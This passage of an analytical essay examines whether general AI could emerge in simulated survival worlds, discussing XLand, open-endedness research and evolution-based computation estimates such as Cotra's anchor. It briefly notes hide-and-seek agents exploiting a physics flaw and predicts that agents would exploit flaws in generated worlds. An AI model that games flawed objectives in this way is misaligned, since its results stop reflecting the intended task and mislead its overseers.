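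The largest training pool combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, giving 25 billion tasks. On 30 new hand-designed tasks, AdA improved from one try to the next about as quickly as human players did. Their final scores are harder to compare than their rates of improvement because the human players complained of lag in the controls. People could also solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely happens in XLand.

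AdA did better with 25 billion training tasks than with 200 million, especially when its network was larger. A larger network helped less when the worlds were too simple. This is decent evidence against Gwern's reply, at least for agents that learn from scratch in simulations. By 2023 task variety had become one of the limits on these agents, and Hughes and colleagues give it as a reason AdA's progress levelled off.

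None of this involved survival. XLand's players never had to eat, and a player "tagged" by an opponent returned to the game three seconds later. The most general agents trained in simulated worlds without human text therefore learned from a wide range of designed goals, without pressure from scarcity.

### How general agents arrived

When XLand appeared, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called it "the GPT-1 of agent/goal-directed AGI", comparing it to the small language model two versions before GPT-3. He guessed that two more papers and a few orders of magnitude more computation would produce the GPT-3 of goal-directed agents. General agents did arrive within a few years, but they developed from GPT-1's line of language models rather than from XLand.

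The research group METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, a more than thousandfold increase in four years. The tasks are mostly computer work, so they leave out many things that animals do easily, but they cover far more useful work than XLand did.

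These models first learned to predict human text. Developers then used reinforcement learning on tasks they had chosen, such as writing code that passes tests or solving problems with known answers. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for proving theorems, shows how the two stages fit together. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), it started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trying to prove statements and having a program check its proofs.

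Silver and Sutton, leading figures in reinforcement learning, argue that simulation fell behind because its problems were too unlike real ones. Agents in what they call the "era of simulation" mastered backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft, which are closed problems with one exact measure of success, whereas real problems are open and have many vague measures. Human text contains examples of people dealing with a vast number of these open problems. AdA had almost no chance to learn that one object can move another, while a language model's training text includes descriptions of levers, brooms and fishing rods.

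This success doesn't refute the hard paths hypothesis. Text is only one training environment, and a very unusual one, because creatures with general intelligence wrote it. General ability could be easy to learn from their writing and still be very hard to learn in a world of food and predators. Survival worlds also haven't had a fair test, since companies have spent far more on language models.

Both hypotheses pose a problem for someone who wants to build AI in a survival world. If easy paths to general ability are common, many environments would work, and the designer could choose a simpler one than a whole ecology. If easy paths are rare, the designer needs some reason to think that scarcity and death are among the few ingredients that matter. Human evolution included both, but that doesn't show they were the ingredients that mattered, because it also included others, such as cooked meat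 and dexterous fingers.

### General work and missing inventions

A defender of survival worlds could say that language models still lack something important, but breadth of ability is no longer an obvious candidate. Anthropic reported exceptional performance in software engineering, knowledge work, vision and scientific research when it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

Together with METR's figures, this makes it very hard to argue that such work requires a survival world, since the models learned from human text and designed tasks. The models could still lack some ability that a survival world would supply.

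Invention is a better candidate for the missing ability. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes experiments in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation to answer the main question of each of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

Agents now make real progress on narrower research tasks, where success is easy to verify. They also find new mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof. So the gap looks widest where good ideas are hard to tell from bad ones.

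Evolution produced eyes and wings without anyone to judge the designs, because survival tested each variant over a lifetime. That test works for wings because flying affects survival. But an agent's lifespan on a simulated grid of food doesn't show whether its new method for training neural networks is any good. Agents could learn to invent such methods only in a world that rewards research, and its designer would have to build in a way of telling good research from bad.

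### The case for generating the environment

Many researchers who take inspiration from evolution agree that a fixed survival world is not enough to produce general ability. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed an "AI-generating algorithm" that would start with very little and learn to produce general AI. Its three parts would search for good network designs, learning algorithms and training environments. He considered the search for environments the hardest and least studied part.

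Clune had two main reasons. The first is that learned solutions tend to replace hand-made ones in machine learning, as happened in computer vision after 2012, when networks that learned their own features overtook systems with hand-designed features. The second is that evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence from scratch. He thought the alternative was for researchers to invent dozens of separate components and then find a way to fit them together, perhaps with an effort like the Apollo programme.

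Clune was nevertheless critical of most artificial-life worlds, because their designers fix the landscape and the rules, then hope that competition will drive further progress. A program that plays itself at virtual football forever, he points out, will not learn to write poetry or invent a flying machine. He wanted algorithms that improve the environment as well as the agent. He also warned against simply rewarding intelligence. Breeding bacteria for their IQ scores would fail, because all of them would score zero.

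POET, which Clune helped to develop, was an early attempt. It pairs each agent with its own landscape, gradually changes the landscapes, and sometimes moves an agent from one to another. Hughes and colleagues report that agents eventually used skills they had learned in other landscapes to cross ones that direct training could not teach them to cross. In terms of the invented example, POET provided uses for the separate parts of the planner. But it too stops producing anything new once the agents can cross every landscape its settings allow.

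Clune thought, with a lot of uncertainty, that his route would reach general AI before the hand-built one. Language models don't fit either description very well. They use a fairly simple learning method on a huge scale, as he would have hoped, but they start from what people have written rather than from scratch. The third part of his route has lately become more practical because a model that has learned from people can write new tasks for itself or for another model.

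### Whether advanced AI has to keep exploring

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* that training is limited by any fixed source of experience, whether text or a simulator. A fixed collection of text is incomplete and goes out of date. A fixed simulator, even one with variable settings, can offer only the experiences its designers allowed for. Their example is a virtual assistant, which will fall behind as the news, products and language change, however well it learns from old conversations.

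They want to wrap the usual training in a second process that keeps looking for new data at the edge of what the learner can do. XLand does a limited version of this. It selects tasks well, but only from those that one generator can produce.

Jiang and colleagues define when one system is more general than another, rather than defining general intelligence in absolute terms. On a given set of tasks, system A is more general than system B if it reaches a passing standard on more of them and does at least as well as B on every task B passes. On AdA's 30 hand-made tasks, neither AdA nor the human players would count as more general, because each could do something the other couldn't. This result is sensible, and it shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of tasks.

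They conclude that a system will keep becoming more general "if and only if" it explores in an open-ended way. This is nearly true by definition, since nothing can keep mastering new tasks without meeting new tasks. It's a good reason to expect any fixed training environment to run out of new tasks eventually. But it doesn't establish whether a particular environment will run out before its agents reach human level, which is what matters for building advanced AI.

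Hughes and colleagues go further and hold that a superhuman AI must be open-ended. They define such an AI as one that can do a wide range of tasks better than any human. People make discoveries and keep building on them, so a superhuman AI would have to do the same. They argue that training on a fixed collection of text is unlikely to be enough, because once the learner has modelled the collection, it has nothing new to learn from it. They admit that an enormous set of records might in principle teach a model how to keep discovering. But people seldom write down the false starts and corrections that lead to an idea, so collecting such records in advance would be very inefficient.

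The argument is reasonable if "superhuman" includes scientific discovery. But a system that invented little could still be transformative if it did most existing jobs better than people. Even if advanced AI has to be open-ended, a survival world is only one possible way to make it so. Hughes and colleagues would start from pretrained models, which have already learned a good deal about what people find interesting. They suggest methods that don't need a survival world, such as letting these models set their own goals, judge and correct their own work, generate tasks, or propose and select variations in an evolutionary search. Their main inspiration is the scientific method, in which people guess, test their guesses against evidence and record what they learn.

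### Experience without hunger

Silver and Sutton make the strongest recent case that AI must learn from the consequences of its own actions. They imagine training a model on what people wrote 5,000 years ago. The model might attribute physical events to spirits in objects, and reading more of the same texts would not correct it. People got from such beliefs to modern physics by testing predictions against the world.

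They see a similar limit in training that relies on human approval. If an expert decides in advance whether a plan looks good, an agent can't get credit for a plan that is better than the expert realises. They would instead use "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens after the agent acts. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, a tutor from exam results, and a program that designs materials from measurements of their strength. The agent would also keep learning for months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation.

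This long stream of experience resembles an animal's life. Silver and Sutton also cite the idea that maximising one simple reward in a complex enough world might produce broad intelligence, because an agent would need many skills to do it. This is close to Ngo's suggestion about agents that gather virtual food. But Silver and Sutton list hunger as only one of many possible signals, alongside others such as profit, exam results and energy use. They prefer rewards that a user can redirect, partly because an agent that pursued a single fixed signal would be hard to steer towards anything else.

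Interaction, competition, scarcity and death usually come together in nature, which makes it easy to credit one of them with what another did. AI systems have combined them in different ways:

| System | Learns from results of its actions | Other agents | Scarce resources | Death | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bejjani and colleagues' worlds | No, only evolves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fetching food from dry land |
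| Neural MMO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Foraging and fighting |
| OpenAI's hide-and-seek | Yes | Yes | No | No | Building shelters, using ramps |
| XLand | Yes | Yes | No | No | Playing many unseen games |
| AdA, single-player version | Yes | No | No | No | Working out new rules in minutes |
| AlphaProof | Yes | No | No | No | Proving olympiad-level theorems |

The systems in the table that trained without scarcity or death developed broader abilities. The table shows that agents can learn a great deal from interaction without scarcity, but it can't show that scarcity does harm, because the systems also differ in computing power, design and purpose. AlphaProof, unlike the others, also had human proofs to start from.

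Scarcity does have some advantages. It gives agents a reason to act without anyone listing goals for them, and it penalises wasteful solutions, such as the wild spinning of Schmidgall and Hays's robot arm. It can also push agents to explore, as crowding seems to have done in Neural MMO.

But survival pressure can discourage the exploration that general ability seems to need. An agent close to starvation risks death by trying something that will probably fail, and if it dies, it can't learn from the mistake. XLand's agents could throw slabs around until one happened to form a ramp because they lost only time when they failed. *TerraLingua*'s most creative agents neglected to eat and soon died out. Animals face the same conflict, and many protect their young while the young play and practise. Ngo lists long childhoods, which postpone the struggle for survival, among the things that may have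 helped people become intelligent.

To measure what scarcity contributes, researchers could train agents in three versions of one varied world. In the first, agents that ran out of food would die. In the second, they would lose points and carry on. In the third, food would be unlimited and agents would pursue a changing list of goals. After the same amount of training, all the agents would attempt the same unfamiliar tasks, as AdA did. If the agents that could die did best, proponents of survival worlds would have the evidence they now lack. Each version would need the same number of agents, because otherwise a difference caused by crowding could be mistaken for an effect of death.

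### Worlds that a model generates

All these simulations depend on what their programmers thought to include. Ngo doubted in 2020 that anyone could soon simulate the flexible ways people handle objects, since even the best video games fell far short. Generated worlds might avoid this problem. A model learns from video how scenes change, then produces the next images in response to an agent's actions, so nobody has to write rules for how a cup falls or a door opens.

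In 2024, Hughes and colleagues suggested combining learned rewards with Genie, a model that generates playable scenes, or with video generators such as Sora, to produce an endless series of tasks more varied and realistic than XLand's. The pretrained agents in *AgentGarten* saw their hide-and-seek world through generated images, and they improved by keeping notes rather than by retraining their networks. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can act in generated worlds more than whether such worlds can produce general ability from scratch.

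An agent can still learn false lessons in a generated world. The hiders in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment learned to push ramps through walls because of a flaw in the physics. A model that predicts the next image will also have flaws, perhaps ones that change from moment to moment, and an agent that trained in such a world for long enough would probably find and exploit them. Generated worlds also contain human knowledge, since people chose what to film and developers often use a pretrained model to help decide which tasks are interesting. That knowledge makes these worlds more promising for training capable agents but less useful for testing whether intelligence would emerge without us.

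## How much computation repeating evolution would take

Designers who want intelligence to emerge in a simulated world, without human text or hand-picked tasks, are trying to repeat part of evolution on a computer. Forecasters conclude that this route can work, because evolution led to people without anyone planning them. They also use evolution to set a rough upper limit on the computation needed. If someone could add up the computation done by all the brains that lived along the way, that total should be enough for any method at least as good as natural selection.

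*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) attributes arguments of this kind to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, and distinguishes two versions. In the first, evolution is evidence that intelligence isn't extremely hard to create, so engineers will probably find their own way to do it. In the second, engineers run evolution itself on fast enough computers. The hope for survival worlds depends mostly on the second version, so it matters how fast the computers would have to be.

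### Counting the operations in every brain

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known estimate. She wanted to know when companies could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She counts computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. Her evolution anchor multiplies three rough figures:

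- Animals with neurons have existed for about 600 million years. That is about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounds to 10¹⁶.
- About 10²¹ animals are alive at any moment. Nearly all of them are nematodes, tiny worms whose population is somewhere between 10²⁰ and 10²².
- Each performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 connections between its neurons.

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

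Larger animals hardly change the total. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each would perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, a little less than the worms' 10²⁵. For most of history there were far fewer people or none.

Cotra treats the result as very uncertain, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and a longer tail towards smaller amounts. She gives a 10% chance that this anchor best describes how much computation transformative AI would need with the methods of 2020, and another 10% chance that it would need even more.

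Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons instead of animals. They started with 10¹⁹ insects, gave each the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating one neuron takes from about 1 to 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, depending on how detailed the simulation is. They conclude that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. The lower figure appears to be a mistake, since their own numbers give 10³⁴. Over a year, 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second adds up to between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, so Cotra's estimate is slightly below the bottom of this range.

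A third method starts from the Earth's energy budget. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, describes an estimate by Ege Erdil, who treated the whole Earth as a computer running on sunlight. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at that minimum the Earth's energy budget would allow about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil then lowered his estimate because one FLOP takes many erasures, real systems waste energy, most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution, and the Earth is warmer than he had first assumed. He arrived at 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. But his reductions add up to anything from 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, so the result could as easily be 10⁴³ or 10⁴⁶. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of the human brain, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and of the whole human body, which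 gave 2 × 10⁴⁰. These figures are close to Cotra's, which is somewhat reassuring, though they too depend on rough assumptions.

### Crystal Nights

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude), Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who compared XLand to GPT-1, describes what a deliberate rerun of evolution might look like. He asks what researchers could have built with the ideas of 2020 if computers had become a trillion times faster. The largest projects then used about 10²³ FLOP, so researchers would have had about 10³⁵.

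One of his five answers is "Crystal Nights", named after a short story. Researchers would build a planet-sized virtual world with better physics and graphics than any video game. They would fill it with primitive creatures whose bodies and minds grow from a virtual genome, then run it for up to a billion simulated years.

By Cotra's estimate, this would take a million times more computation than they had. Kokotajlo thinks they could make up the difference by interfering:

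- They could start with large-brained land animals instead of worms, which he guesses would save a factor of at least 10 to 100.
- They could make big brains cheap to run, let creatures come back to life several times, or let parents pass on parts of their trained networks.
- They could stop wasteful contests such as the one for bigger antlers, raise the mutation rate, and shake up any species that got stuck.
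- They could scatter monoliths around the world that dispense food to creatures that solve reasoning puzzles. Some of the monoliths might even teach English.

Only the first of these has a number, so the factor of a million is more a hope than an estimate. The monoliths look the most powerful because they make survival depend directly on reasoning. But someone has to write suitable puzzles for each generation, which is the "problem problem" that competition was supposed to solve.

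Kokotajlo puts the chance of transformative AI in this scenario at 90%, but that figure covers all five of his projects, and two of the others scale up networks that play games or predict text.

### The cost of the world

Cotra's 10⁴¹ estimate covers only nervous systems. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objects that neurons respond to what an animal senses, so a simulation also has to compute the animal's surroundings. A program that learns Go likewise has to keep track of the board. He can't say how much computation this adds, because nobody knows how detailed a world must be for intelligence to evolve in it. His examples range from Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, to a full-sized planet with a realistic atmosphere, which might be far beyond any supercomputer.

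Ahuja and Schmidt set out to narrow this range. Over a billion years, the Minecraft hardware would add 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the hardware for one atmospheric simulation would add 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible beside 10⁴¹, but they cover only a single game or a coarse atmosphere with no worms. At the other extreme, the blogger Meandering Moose estimated 10⁶⁰ FLOP by allowing one FLOP per second for every atom in ten billion people, then multiplying by a million to cover other life and the environment.

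Ahuja and Schmidt then spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that would be enough, and gave up. They also noted that guessing at such a world would undermine the anchor's appeal, which is that it rests on what evolution actually did rather than on speculation.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the world has to be realistic. They expect a purpose-built environment that rewards abstract reasoning to work better than a copy of nature, which also rewards fast reflexes and sharp eyesight. Cotra likewise thinks the learner will probably need more computation than its world, since game-playing programs and the games they play need roughly similar amounts.

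Kokotajlo replied to Sempere by asking how good a world one could afford without changing the total much. The brains use 10²⁵ FLOP per simulated second. If the world used another 4 × 10²⁴, the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to 1.4 × 10⁴¹, which is nothing compared with the uncertainty. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres:

4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁴) = 8 × 10⁹ FLOP per square metre per simulated second

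A 10-by-10-metre plot would get 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, more than Sempere's figure for Minecraft. Kokotajlo rounds this up to 10¹² and compares it to giving each plot its own high-end graphics card. He thinks that would probably be enough.

It looks much less generous from a worm's point of view:

4 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10²¹ = 4,000 FLOP per worm per simulated second

Kokotajlo gives 10,000 FLOP per second per worm, apparently because he divided the computation budgeted for brains, instead of that for the world, by the number of worms. At 4,000, a worm's surroundings get less than half as much computation as its nervous system, and each plot's graphics card has to simulate the surroundings of 200 million worms. If each worm's surroundings were simulated separately at 10¹¹ FLOP per second, the total would be 10²¹ worms × 10¹¹ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴⁸ FLOP, ten million times the anchor.

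Kokotajlo doubts that the worms matter and would rather budget for ten billion human-sized creatures, which would get 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each. That's reasonable, but almost all of Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP is for simulating worm brains. An estimate that leaves out the worms' surroundings because worms don't matter should also leave out their brains and be recalculated from the animals that do matter.

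Others in the same discussion raised practical objections. Animals and water move from one plot to the next, so the computers would have to keep exchanging data across the boundaries. Kokotajlo suggested using less computation on empty regions, but a region has to be consistent when a creature comes back, and storing what was there takes memory. A world where many agents affect one another is also hard to split into parts that run at the same time. Kokotajlo accepted that the run might take decades even with enough computing power. He correctly considered this irrelevant to a count of operations, but it makes the count a poor guide to when anyone could finish.

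He also pointed out that adding six orders of magnitude would hardly change most forecasts, because few forecasters gave the anchor much weight. The increase matters more to someone who wants to evolve intelligence in a simulated world.

### What one large run used

Bejjani and colleagues report enough detail to compare a real survival world with the anchor. Their most populous runs, in an ocean world where agents could see, averaged about 63,000 agents with 22,529 weights each. The estimate below rounds these to 60,000 and 25,000. It assumes every agent runs its network once per step and each weight takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A full run is 2 million steps, although the researchers stopped these runs at 1.7 million.

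60,000 × 25,000 × 2 × 2,000,000 = 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

That is about 25 orders of magnitude below the anchor. The table shows where the gap comes from.

| | Cotra's estimate | Ocean run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals alive at once | 10²¹ | 6 × 10⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| FLOP by each, per second or step | 10⁴ | 5 × 10⁴ | 0.2 |
| Seconds or steps | 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Total FLOP | 10⁴¹ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

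The gap exists because evolution had vastly more individuals and more time. The agents' brains don't explain it, since each network performs five times as many operations per step as Cotra assigns to a nematode per second.

The researchers ran each simulation on one Nvidia H100 chip. With the 16-bit numbers these networks use, an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, so the networks' arithmetic for an entire run would take it about six seconds. A full ocean run takes 13.9 hours, long enough for 5 × 10¹⁹ operations at peak speed, or about 8,000 times what the networks needed. (Beach runs of the same size take about ten hours, enough for 3.6 × 10¹⁹.)

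Something other than arithmetic in the networks must have taken up nearly all that time. At 40 steps per second, each step lasts 25 milliseconds, and the networks' arithmetic accounts for about 3 microseconds of it. Memory accounts for more. Every agent has its own weights, so at each step the chip has to fetch 60,000 × 25,000 numbers of two bytes each. That is 3 gigabytes, which takes about a millisecond at the H100's top memory speed of roughly 3 terabytes per second. (A company training a language model largely avoids this problem, because the chip can use each weight it fetches on many pieces of text.)

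The simulator probably spent most of the remaining 24 milliseconds on the world. It has to move water across a million cells, work out what each agent sees, settle collisions, handle births and deaths, and record statistics. Programs rarely reach a chip's peak speeds, so the networks and their memory may have taken several times longer than these figures suggest. Even so, the world seems to have used much more of the chip's time than the brains did, which is evidence for Sempere's objection. Larger brains would take a larger share of the time. The run also doesn't establish how many operations a world needs, because a chip can be busy without doing much arithmetic.

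If one step counts as one second, rerunning Cotra's 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution would take about eight million years at 40 steps per second. At 750 steps per second, the speed of the smallest worlds, it would still take more than 400,000 years. Extra chips make it possible to simulate a larger world, but they can't run the steps in parallel, because each step starts from the result of the one before.

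### How far the largest training runs would get

Leading companies seldom publish how much computation they use for their newest models, so the size of the largest training run of 2026 is uncertain. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. In Cotra's terms, that is 50 seconds of evolution. A generous estimate for 2026 is a million H100s running at peak speed for a year, which would perform about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is less than an hour of evolution and about one three-trillionth of the computation needed for the full rerun.

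Cotra uses this kind of comparison to argue that AI won't need as much computation as evolution did. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, less than a second's worth of evolution. If engineers needed as much computation as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. The contrast is much greater for language models, which can write software and prove theorems. But they learned from text written by people whose brains had already evolved, so their training computation doesn't include most of what evolution used.

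Another of Cotra's anchors is the computation a human brain performs by the age of 32. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 10⁹ seconds, this comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor. On these figures, a human brain needs relatively little computation to learn, and nearly all the computation in the evolution anchor went into finding a brain that could learn so well. Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is 500 times the lifetime figure and one 200-trillionth of the evolution anchor.

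### Whether evolution was lucky

All these estimates assume that a second run of evolution would probably succeed. The first run's success is weak evidence for this. Suppose a million planets have life. Intelligent beings might evolve on half of them if intelligence evolves easily, or on only one if it takes extraordinary luck. In either case, any beings who wonder about their origins will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet.

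Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. In their extreme case, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level intelligence, yet the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced intelligence there, as would intelligent observers anywhere. Ngo's argument for the hard paths hypothesis, based on the conditions that made humans intelligent, rests on the same effect.

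Philosophers disagree about what people should conclude from their own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers exist. In the example, their existence would then favour easy evolution by 500,000 to 1 (treating each planet's inhabitants as one observer). Shulman and Bostrom note that some people object to this because it settles the question with almost no biology. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. All of those observers see that evolution succeeded on their planet, so seeing this favours neither theory.

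If evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in a million, a designer would need about a million reruns on average, raising the computation required from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ operations. If the odds are one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no conceivable computer could complete enough reruns.

Evidence from other branches of the evolutionary tree partly avoids this problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the examples of octopuses, elephants and corvids, the family that includes crows. People could have evolved and asked the question even if octopuses had stayed as simple as clams, so the fact that several lineages became clever separately is evidence that evolution doesn't need extraordinary luck to get that far.

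This only partly solves the problem, because these animals share ancestors with us. They all inherited complex cells and neurons, so their intelligence is not evidence of how likely those earlier steps were. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, describes an argument by the biochemist Nick Lane that complex cells came from a very unlikely merger of two simpler ones, and that large organisms could not have evolved without it. If Lane is right, octopuses and people both exist because of that one merger.

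Octopuses and crows also fall well short of human abilities. Hannun reports that multicellular life evolved at least 25 times and flight four times (in insects, birds, bats and pterosaurs), but human-like intelligence only once. A trait that evolved only once isn't necessarily hard to evolve. Hannun points out that an environment can select strongly for a trait but have room for few species with it. One intelligent species might leave little room for a second.

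The timing of evolution's steps is also evidence of how much luck was involved. If life had to get through several very unlikely steps and did so in time, those steps would tend to be spread evenly over the planet's history, hundreds of millions of years apart. Erdil argues that the abilities that matter for general intelligence all developed within the last ten million years, which is too fast for steps of that kind. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he puts the correction for luck at between zero and six orders of magnitude. They warn that his numbers depend heavily on one model, by the economist Robin Hanson, of how often civilisations arise.

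Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". They think the evidence rules out many particular ways in which intelligence could have been very hard to evolve. But they say the possibility that intelligence is exceedingly hard to evolve remains open unless one accepts the self-indication assumption.

### What engineers could leave out

Most of natural selection's work was unnecessary for producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom observe that much of that work went into body chemistry, which computers don't need, and into endless contests between parasites and immune systems. The same fatal mutations also kept recurring. Cotra adds that natural populations were as large as the food supply allowed, which is probably far larger than a search for intelligence requires. Whether an animal left offspring also depended heavily on luck, whereas a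 designer could test for the desired abilities directly.

Shulman and Bostrom admit they can't estimate the total saving, which "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". The table applies those figures, and the million-fold saving Kokotajlo hoped for, to Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹.

| Saving | FLOP still needed | Time at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁴¹ | 3 trillion years on a million H100s |
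| 5 orders of magnitude | 10³⁶ | 30 million years on a million H100s |
| 6 (Crystal Nights) | 10³⁵ | 3 million years on a million H100s |
| 10 | 10³¹ | 300 years on a million H100s |
| 25 | 10¹⁶ | 10 seconds on one H100 |

A designer would need to cut the computation by about 12 or 13 orders of magnitude before rerunning evolution became feasible. A cut of 25 orders of magnitude looks far too optimistic for the survival worlds that exist so far. It would leave about as much computation as the networks used in the ocean run, where agents learned to find food and aim their attacks.

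Cotra's figure already excludes some of the computation that a simulation could obviously skip. Hannun recommends beginning with a digital version of simple multicellular organisms, because life took about 3.5 billion years to produce large ones and engineers understand them fairly well. But Cotra starts counting at the first neurons, which came later still, so following this advice would not reduce her figure of 10⁴¹. She also suspects that she left out some necessary computation, such as simulating the DNA of animals with very few neurons.

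Designers can save more computation by building more into the simulation, but Hannun warns that each such choice may rule out the path that would have worked. His compromise is to supply the first genomes, a way of copying them and a test of fitness, then let all three evolve. He also considers designing intelligence directly, as engineers designed aeroplanes without repeating the evolution of flight, which happened four times in nature.

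Repeating evolution may take less computation if the simulated animals face less hunger and danger. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the shorter an animal's expected life, the less time it has to benefit from being able to learn. Very deadly environments therefore weaken selection for intelligence.
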